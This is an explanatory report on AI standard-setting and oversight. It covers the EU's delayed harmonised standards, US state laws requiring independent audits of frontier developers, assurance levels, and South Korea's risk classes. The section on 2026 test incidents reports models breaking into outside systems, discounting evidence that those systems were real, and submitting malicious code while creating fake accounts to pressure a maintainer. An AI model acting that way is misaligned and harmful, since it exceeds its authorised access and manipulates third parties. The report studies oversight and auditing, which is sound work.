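Several bodies could have written such standards. SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, the international organisations that published ISO/IEC 42001, and each member country has an equal vote. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up their AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary guidance, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests advanced models. TC260 is the Chinese committee that wrote the sampling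 rules for training data. Britain, Japan and other countries have government institutes for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023.

| Body | Expertise | Legitimacy | Speed | Independence from AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SC 42 | Broad, but limited on the most advanced models | High, since many countries vote | Slow | Limited, since industry leads much of the work |
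| JTC 21 | Broad, including product law | High in Europe | Slow | Disputed |
| NIST and CAISI | Strong on measurement and testing | Mainly American | Faster | Public bodies, but open to political direction |
| TC260 | Strong on data and content rules | Mainly Chinese | Faster | Works within a state system |
| AI safety institutes | Strong on testing advanced models | Governments, but only a few | Faster | Public bodies that need companies' cooperation |
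| Frontier Model Forum | Very strong, since members build the models | Low | Potentially fast | None |

None of these bodies does well in every column. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found the same trade-off when it compared groups of countries. It rated a small group of like-minded governments high on expertise and responsiveness but low on legitimacy, and gave the opposite ratings to a group with SC 42's wide membership. SC 42 typically revises a standard every five years, although it can do so sooner. The safety institutes looked promising because they combine technical staff with government authority, but by 2024 they had done little standards work.

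In the EU, legal status matters more than any of these qualities. Only harmonised standards and common specifications give a company the presumption of conformity. The Commission can adopt common specifications itself, and it asked CEN and CENELEC to write the harmonised standards for high-risk AI. The other bodies matter mainly as sources of text that JTC 21 can adopt or adapt.

### From proposal to vote

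A European standard starts as a proposal, which the committee has to approve as a new work item. A working group of experts then drafts the text and tries to reach consensus. Consensus generally means that no important party still firmly opposes the text, even if not everyone agrees with it.

The draft then goes to a public enquiry. National standards bodies collect comments in their own countries and have 12 weeks to vote. JTC 21 has 17 organisations with partner or liaison status, which can comment too, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. After the committee has dealt with the comments, the national bodies normally vote formally on the final text.

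The table follows EN 18286, the standard on quality management and the first to get through the whole process for the AI Act.

| Stage | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Commission requests standards | May 2023 |
| Committee approves the proposal | October 2024 |
| Public enquiry | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Formal vote closes | 11 June 2026 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 |
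| Commission's citation appears in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

The last step, which gives the standard its legal effect, came three years and five months after the request. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, identifies the legal instrument as Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

### Why the drafts were late

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. When CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, the Commission issued a revised request in June 2025. The European Parliament's research service gives the new deadline as August 2025, while a presentation to the Council of the EU gives August 2026. Only EN 18286 was ready by the later date.

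The standards were late partly because the Commission requested them more than a year before the AI Act was final, so the experts began work on requirements that could still change. The presentation to the Council also described the standards as technically complex and the first of their kind.

JTC 21 could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard on AI management, as it stood either. The European Commission concluded that the standard uses a different concept of risk from the AI Act and has a different objective. According to Smith, another difference is that a company using ISO/IEC 42001 can select from a list of controls, while a harmonised standard may not leave such choices to the provider. The AI Office had indicated by May 2024 that the international standard did not fully match the Act, and the committee approved the proposal for a European one five months later.

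In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found basic problems with the standards' structure and scope, how detailed the technical requirements were, and how the standards fitted together.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved two measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry result was positive.

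CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the shortcut as exceptional and temporary. The working groups would still see each draft and could make final comments, and the enquiry would remain open to everyone. But if a standard skips the formal vote, the committee deals with the enquiry comments only in the next version. If a disability organisation pointed out in the enquiry that a draft's bias test ignores disabled people, the Commission could still cite the standard with the flawed test, and companies could rely on it until a corrected version replaced it.

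EN 18286 went to a formal vote anyway, so it is not an example of the shortcut in full.

### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. "Quality" here means compliance with the law rather than customer satisfaction.

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) includes much of the draft that went to public enquiry. Applied to the vendor of CV-screening software, the draft would require it to:

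- identify every legal requirement that applies to the software and review the list regularly;
- write a strategy for meeting those requirements, and give named roles responsibility for it;
- control how it designs and tests the software and how it manages data;
- manage its suppliers, including the developer of the underlying model;
- control changes to the software, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents;
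- correct failures and review whether the whole arrangement works.

For each requirement on the software itself, such as accuracy or human oversight, the vendor must choose how to show compliance. It can use a cited harmonised standard, the Commission's common specifications, another standard or its own technical solution. In the draft's example, a company that makes AI-enabled fall detectors develops its own method from a detailed risk assessment.

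A vendor that follows EN 18286 gets a presumption that its management system is adequate, but not that its software is accurate, secure or properly supervised. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says the standard "changes everything". Other standards cover risk management, data governance, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and the European Parliament's research service reported in October 2026 that all of these were still in development.

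The missing standard on risk management, EN 18228, is particularly important because the enquiry draft of EN 18286 relied on it for definitions of risk, harm, severity and fundamental rights. EN 18228 was only a working draft at the time.

The wait could be longer for general-purpose models, since the Commission had not requested any standards for them by October 2026. If it requested one in December 2026 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would take legal effect in May 2030. Developers would probably have replaced today's models several times by then. The code of practice is quicker to write and revise, which is a good reason to use it, even though it offers companies less legal protection.

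### The law waits for the standards

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. By late 2025, companies risked having to comply without the standards meant to guide them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that industry and member states raised concerns, and that the Commission proposed changes to the Act on 19 November 2025.

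The result was Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June, and it was signed on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

| | Original start | New start |
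| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the regulation's preamble, the European Parliament and Council link the postponement directly to the late standards. They also blame delays in setting up national authorities and the arrangements for assessing compliance, so faster drafting alone might not have been enough to keep the original dates.

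The postponement also exempts some systems sold after the new date. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before that date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor that first sells a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore still sell it in 2029. A significant design change would end the exemption, which limits its value for software that needs frequent updates and gives vendors a reason to delay major improvements.

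The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again. EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a draft whose enquiry starts in mid-December 2026 would gain legal effect around the time the duties for listed uses begin, leaving companies no time to apply it beforehand. Skipping the formal vote could save some months.

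*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the delay only gives the EU more time, because the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and later dates don't change that. If companies mainly lack instructions, as the official explanation implies, the standards will help them. But if Raposo is right that the duties themselves are excessive, clear instructions will help companies calculate the cost of compliance without reducing it.

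Lawmakers postponed companies' duties because the committee was late, so a company that wants its duties to start later now has less reason to help a committee finish on time. Officials attributed the delay to complexity and late preparation and did not mention deliberate obstruction, but the same incentive will exist for the next set of standards.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, claims that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the biggest technology firms have too many seats on JTC 21. The European Commission, by contrast, cites a survey that the committee's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. Civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in that survey.

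The dispute is hard to settle because there is no public list of the experts' employers. Even the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The survey's categories are also ambiguous, since an "independent" could be a consultant with clients in the industry. A count of members is also a poor measure of influence, because an employee whose company pays for two days of drafting a week can shape a text far more than a volunteer who attends one meeting a month.

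Other interests are also represented. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes ANEC as a contributor to EN 18286 from the beginning.

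These groups have limited means. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but these grants cover their work on all standards, not only those for AI. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

### The complaint and the right to read the law

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

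The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how standards organisations produce them. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because people should have free access to the law. Standards organisations sell their texts, so the second ruling threatens part of their income.

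The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that are part of EU law. But it argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. On this reading, the public gained a right to see EN 18286 in October 2026, too late to influence the text. During the enquiry, people could comment through their national standards bodies, but they had no right to see how the experts had reached the draft or whose proposals the experts had rejected.

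The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, having found no maladministration by the Commission (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, it nevertheless announced a request that the Commission be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### How strong the safeguards are

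The Commission defends industry's role mainly by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes people who have built AI systems. Companies are also the standards' main users, and a standard they can't apply would protect nobody. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, companies that provide AI systems could not take part.

This is a good argument against excluding companies but a weaker one against disclosure, because JTC 21 could publish each expert's employer and clients without removing anyone. The Commission replies that the standards organisations are private bodies with their own rules, and that someone would first have to assess how publication would affect their business model. The code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing, without consent, who else took part when they use information from outside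 the official minutes.

The defenders also point to several checks on what companies can achieve:

- National standards bodies vote, so no company can approve a standard by itself.
- Anyone can comment during the public enquiry.
- Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and the Commission reviews each standard before citing it.
- After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

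The Commission's review can be strict. Officials rejected ISO/IEC 42001 and found fault with the drafts in 2025. The national votes are less independent than they look, because the bodies that vote also appoint the experts who write the text. A company with influence in several countries can therefore influence both the drafting and the vote. The enquiry helps only those with the time and knowledge to read a technical draft, and under the October 2025 shortcut their comments may have to wait for the next version. A formal objection comes after companies have begun to rely on the standard.

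These checks are better at catching contradictions between a text and the law than convenient choices on points the law doesn't cover.

### Acceptable risk to fundamental rights

The AI Act does not say how much risk is acceptable, including risk to fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment. Product safety committees have long set limits for physical dangers, such as how hot a surface may get, because engineers can measure the temperature and doctors know when it burns skin. Limits are harder to set for risks to rights.

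Suppose a CV-ranking tool wrongly rejects 4 per cent of qualified men and 6 per cent of qualified women. If 10,000 qualified women apply, it rejects 600 of them, 200 more than it would at the men's rate. A committee can specify how to measure the gap and how many test cases a reliable figure needs. But whether the gap is acceptable depends on factors that courts usually weigh case by case, such as whether a fairer tool exists and whether rejected applicants can have a person review the decision.

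The draft of EN 18286 mostly specifies how to reach a judgement, and its definition of severity does not imply a numerical measure. The severity of a harm to rights depends on its nature and strength, how many people it affects, whether it can be remedied, and whether those at risk are children or other especially exposed people. To check whether safeguards work, the provider can consult affected people, test in real conditions, or ask independent experts and the authorities that protect fundamental rights.

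The Commission's criteria for accepting standards are hard to satisfy together here. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. If the committee limited the gap between men and women to one percentage point, it would come close to interpreting what equal treatment requires, but if it set no limit, the provider would choose one.

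A common limit set by the committee would apply equally to all competitors, and small vendors would not have to invent their own. Even an imperfect limit might protect applicants better than one chosen by a company that profits from the tool. But the committee's members are unelected, outsiders can't see whom they work for, and the presumption of conformity would shift the burden of proof onto any authority that thought the limit too generous.

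The committee could sensibly decide how to measure a risk, what evidence to keep and whom to consult, while a body that answers to voters sets the limit. The AI Act already allows this, because the Commission can adopt its own common specifications. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. If neither the committee nor the Commission set a limit, the vendor of the CV-ranking tool would decide whether the 200 additional rejections were acceptable, and a regulator or court would review that decision only after the tool was in use.

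## 2026: independent audits of frontier developers

In July 2026, while the European standards were still pending, Illinois passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Brundage and colleagues had published the most detailed plan for such audits in January. They propose that outsiders with access to a developer's non-public information check whether its safety and security claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. The plan's 48 contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could conduct some of the audits.

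### What the auditors would examine

The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as a customer using a model for a cyberattack;
- unintended behaviour, such as false medical information or an AI agent pursuing the wrong goal;
- poor information security, which could let someone steal a model or users' data;
- social effects that emerge from wide use, such as addiction to AI or chatbots that make self-harm easier.

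This is broader than the American state laws on frontier AI, which concern catastrophes. Illinois, for example, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires the harm to come from a single incident, so deaths linked to a chatbot in many separate cases would not count.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one system can give a false impression of the rest. A developer's public chatbot might have strong safeguards while its staff use a research model with fewer restrictions and wider access to the company's computers. The developer might also loosen a filter the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, such as a model and the tools that let it act on its answers. Safeguards on the public service also do little good if thieves can copy the model from a poorly protected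 server.

The auditors would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware records are useful because a large amount of unexplained computation could reveal a training run that the company had not disclosed.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which indicates how much confidence readers can have in an audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is. A company could therefore get a damning report at the highest level. The costs in the table are very rough estimates.

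| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Several versions of a model through an online interface, and a few internal documents | Some of the model's internal workings, sample logs, full safety cases, incident records and staff interviews | Everything inside the models, all training data, and authority to examine any decision | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections |
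| What auditors still assume | The company's statements are largely true | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks |
| Feasible | Already | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |
| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

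The plan recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 is so limited that some other fields would not call it an audit.

AAL-2 can catch carelessness and selective reporting, such as a company publishing only its favourable test results. Catching deliberate concealment generally requires AAL-3, at which someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that a rich and determined developer will cheat if it can. A government might assume this when checking whether a rival country is complying with an agreement.

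The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 look optimistic. They depended on large investments beginning soon after January 2026, when the plan described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. AAL-3 also relies on cryptographic evidence of how a company trained its models, and researchers have tested most methods for producing it only on small models.

### One claim at two levels

A developer might claim that its model weights are secure. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The auditors first need a version of the claim they can check, such as that only 12 named engineers can copy the main model's weights and that the system logs every copy.

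At AAL-1, questioning the model hardly helps, because its answers reveal almost nothing about how the company stores the weights. The auditors would read the security policy, find out who is responsible for it and interview a few key staff. They might find obvious gaps in the policy. If not, they could report that they found nothing in three weeks to contradict the claim, but they would be taking the company's word that the list of 12 engineers was complete.

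At AAL-2, the auditors could compare the list with the permissions on the storage system, examine a sample of the logs, and ask engineers how they get access in practice. They might find that 60 people can copy the weights because a research team never gave up the access it needed for an old project. They could still miss a second copy in a customer's data centre, or a theft that managers had deliberately left out of the incident records.

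The audit also needs a criterion for "secure". Controls that stop a careless employee may not stop a foreign intelligence service, so the developer has to specify which attackers it claims to keep out. Thieves have already taken intellectual property related to AI research from at least two frontier developers.

### Why questioning the model is not enough

Much of the case for deeper access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). With black-box access, an auditor can only give a model inputs and observe its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights, follow the internal calculations and train the model further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers information such as the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

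An auditor with black-box access has to guess which prompts might reveal a problem, because there are too many possible prompts to try them all. White-box access lets the auditor calculate which changes to a prompt would bring the model closer to failing, which makes the search much more efficient. It also helps the auditor find abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. If a model refuses to help with a dangerous task, the auditor can briefly train it to stop refusing, as someone who stole the weights could, and then test whether it can do the task.

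Auditors with white-box access can inspect every weight in a large model and still miss a dangerous tendency, because researchers don't yet understand much of what happens inside these models.

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving auditors a copy of a model's weights, because it could be stolen. But auditors don't necessarily need one. They can work on the developer's premises, or send their analysis to run on its servers and receive only the results. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on evaluations that protected both sides' secrets. Hiding the tests matters because the developer could otherwise train the model to pass them. The trial used only small systems not in commercial use.

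### When tests reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. After an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company reported that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

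CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

In a July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It described the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and reported no resulting harm.

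These cases strengthened the argument for auditing the whole company. Some of the harm came from tests, so an audit limited to released products could have missed the danger. Deeper access to the model would not have been enough either, because someone also had to notice that the test environment was connected to the internet. Auditors can also cause such incidents, as the British case showed, and should have to show that they can contain the models they test.

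The push for state audit laws began before the incidents. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on several of the bills, writes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that state lawmakers were already at work when the Hugging Face attack made the world aware of the problem. The Illinois Senate had passed its bill in the spring by 52 votes to 5, according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The disclosures mainly gave supporters a concrete example, and they raised doubts about whether the laws cover the right events.

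### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law largely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act but is the only one of the three to require an independent audit. It covers the same large developers as SB 53.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these companies to publish a safety framework and follow it from 1 January 2028. They must also hire an auditor every year, starting on that date or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether it has "substantially complied" with the part of the law that covers the framework, reports on new models and false statements about catastrophic risk. The required audit does not cover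 the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, which is in a separate part of the law.

The audit therefore mostly tests whether a company keeps its own promises, as the law firm Akerman explains. For example, one developer might promise that outside biologists will test every model before release, while another promises to consult experts "where appropriate". If the first developer misses one test, the auditor has to report a material deviation, but the second could consult nobody and still get a clean report.

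Auditors must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes or copies. The law doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself, which an auditor would need in order to repeat a safety test. It doesn't set an assurance level either, so two audits of very different depth could both comply.

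Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state emergency agency and the attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted report, so they depend on the developer's view of what is too sensitive to share unless they obtain more another way, such as through a lawsuit.

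The law sets a date for hiring the auditor but no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

Most or all of the 2026 break-ins would probably have fallen outside the Illinois duty to report incidents. A "critical safety incident" generally requires death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases, and the fake accounts in the British test targeted an outsider. The law requires every framework to address internal use, so an auditor could still examine whether the developer had followed its framework's rules on it.

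### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California passed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider their technical expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending them, for instance if they misrepresent something in an audit report or have a cybersecurity lapse.

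SB 813 gives developers one possible reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it. This is weaker protection than the EU's presumption of conformity, and an unfavourable audit could presumably help the person suing.

AB 1405 sets up a public register of auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with state AI law without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, giving them less reason to please a possible future employer.

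Virginia has gone least far. The text of HB 797 in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) orders a legislative commission only to evaluate whether a system for independent auditors would be feasible and what effect it would have. The study must consider existing standards, other states' practices and the cost to the state. The Transparency Coalition describes the bill more strongly, as an instruction to recommend licensing legislation.

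| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main effect | Requires annual audits | Recognises qualified auditors | Registers auditors | Orders a feasibility study |
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Audit criterion | The law and the developer's own framework | Standards still to come | Compliance with state law | None |
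| What gets published | Summary and redacted audit report | Criteria for auditors | Register of auditors | None specified for audits |
| Main deadline | January 2028 | January 2028 | January 2029 | None for audits |

The Illinois and California laws are poorly coordinated. Illinois will require audits from the day California's criteria are due, a year before California's register has to open. Illinois also doesn't require its auditors to be recognized by California. The first auditors will therefore start work before either state has had time to learn which auditors are competent.

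### Britain's roadmap and Amodei's proposal

Britain has also focused first on auditors, but without legislation. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to bring together experts and industry bodies to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills auditors need and guidance on the information they should receive. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The department considered certifying individual professionals a more promising start than accrediting whole firms, partly because the standards were still immature. The roadmap covers all kinds of AI, so it contains little specific to frontier developers.

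Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants much stronger legislation but opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, governments could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

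Evaluators working inside the laboratories would be closer to AAL-3 than to an annual visit. They could notice a badly configured test before it began, whereas an Illinois auditor might read about it months later. But they would work beside the developer's staff every day, so their independence would depend heavily on who employed them and who they could report problems to.

### Washington and the states

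The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against a patchwork of state laws. He used it to create an AI Litigation Task Force under the US attorney general to challenge those laws, and urged Congress to set national rules, according to the Illinois radio station Cities 92.9. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Congress could override state laws directly through pre-emption.

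Congress was divided in 2026 over whether federal law should pre-empt state AI laws. AI Law Wiki's *Legislation* lists a White House policy framework from March that called for pre-emption and a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that included it. The same month, three House members introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to stop the federal government from overriding state AI laws. By May, Trump had suggested an order on how developers should report powerful models to federal officials.

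Supporters of the Illinois law see it partly as a substitute for federal action. Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reports. OpenAI endorsed the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard and called the approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A developer that must meet nearly the same rules in several large states may find it easier to apply them everywhere.

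The Illinois law lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state agency finds it broadly equivalent or stricter. The federal rules would have to include independent audits, so a reporting requirement alone would not be enough. If Congress expressly overrode state audit laws without requiring audits itself, this clause could not keep those laws in force.

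### The objections

The most serious objection is that auditors have no settled criteria. At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature for this reason and warned that a register would "breed distrust" by encouraging audits of uneven quality, according to Citizen Portal. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, raises similar concerns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which describes how hard it is to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want and finds little agreement on the main risks.

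Auditors can already check many facts without a general standard of safety. They can establish whether a company ran the tests it reported, whether the audited model is the one customers use, and how many people can copy the model's weights. Auditors would also learn from these checks what a better standard should contain. But the checks can't determine whether a model that passed all its developer's tests is safe enough to release, and auditors should make that clear in any public report.

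There are also few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists in fields such as biology and computer security, so that no single firm needs every skill. They also recommend legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, since testing a system's defences can expose them to legal claims. These measures would help, but people who understand frontier models can often earn more by building them than by auditing them, so a law that suddenly requires many audits could lower the quality of those audits.

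Cost is a weaker objection for the companies that Illinois covers. For a company above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Audits could be a heavier burden for small developers if lawmakers extended the duty to them. The penalties are also low relative to revenue. A company that skips its first audit faces a maximum fine of $1 million, about the price of a basic AAL-2 audit, although later violations can cost up to $3 million each.

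An audit could also give false comfort. Customers might read "no serious problems found" as proof of safety, even if the auditors spent only three weeks with one model and took most documents on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its assurance level and remaining assumptions, and that its conclusions lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Illinois law requires auditors to describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, which helps expert readers. But it requires an audit only once a year, and a company can change its models and safeguards many times between audits.

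Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had used the term for Amodei's November plan. Large developers can afford compliance more easily than new rivals, and their lobbyists had urged lawmakers to make the Illinois bill resemble the other states' laws. The revenue threshold partly addresses this concern by exempting small competitors, but it doesn't stop large developers from influencing what auditors look for. California's working groups on audit standards must include both engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts, and the balance between them will affect how much influence developers have.

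### Who audits the auditors

Solving several of these problems requires someone to supervise the auditors. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that merely writing more audit standards could make matters worse, because companies would face more and more inconsistent documents and could ignore them. The paper proposes a permanent board that would develop audit methods and revise them as AI changes. The board would cover the whole development process, not only the finished product.

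Brundage and colleagues base their model on accounting. The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. The PCAOB sets standards for auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. An AI version would be a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would have public authority because the government would approve its standards, but as a separate body it could hire experts and update its methods faster than a ministry could.

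The Transparency Coalition uses the same history to argue that auditors have strong reasons to be honest, because Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed along with its client's reputation. But Andersen also had a reputation to lose before the scandal, and it still approved Enron's accounts. The PCAOB has not made financial audits reliably good either. Its staff reported serious deficiencies in about 46 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2023, although they choose many audits because they expect problems. Financial auditors also work with accounting rules that took decades to develop, and an AI board would start without comparable rules.

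A board could still do things that competing auditors can't. It could run a central fund and carry out repeat checks, as in the Gujarat experiment. It could also read unredacted reports from several companies and warn all of them when it found a shared weakness, such as test environments with an unintended internet connection. California's agency will have some of the necessary powers, since it will be able to suspend recognised auditors and remove registered ones. However, SB 813 doesn't require it to inspect their audits, and Illinois has no comparable body.

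## 2024 to 2026: risk classification outside the European Union

The Illinois and California audit laws apply to a few companies that build the largest models. Most job applicants are more likely to encounter an ordinary product, such as a tool that ranks CVs, which the EU classes as high-risk. Other governments have also had to decide whether to classify such tools by risk. South Korea and Vietnam passed laws with risk classes, and Brazil's Senate approved a bill with them. Colorado passed a law in 2024 and replaced it before it applied. Japan chose to have no classes, and China published a voluntary grading system.

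### South Korea's single class

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) shows that the Act has a simpler structure than the EU's four risk levels. Most duties apply to one class, "high-impact AI", and separate transparency duties apply to generative AI.

A system is high-impact if it serves one of the listed areas and could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists ten areas, including drinking water, medical devices, nuclear safety, and evaluations of people such as "employment and loan assessments". The government can add others by decree.

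In South Korea, companies classify their own systems or ask the government to do it, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The operator of a high-impact system must manage its risks, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. The operator must also explain the system's results and main criteria and summarise its training data, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The Korean guideline on these duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, uses recruitment as its worked example.

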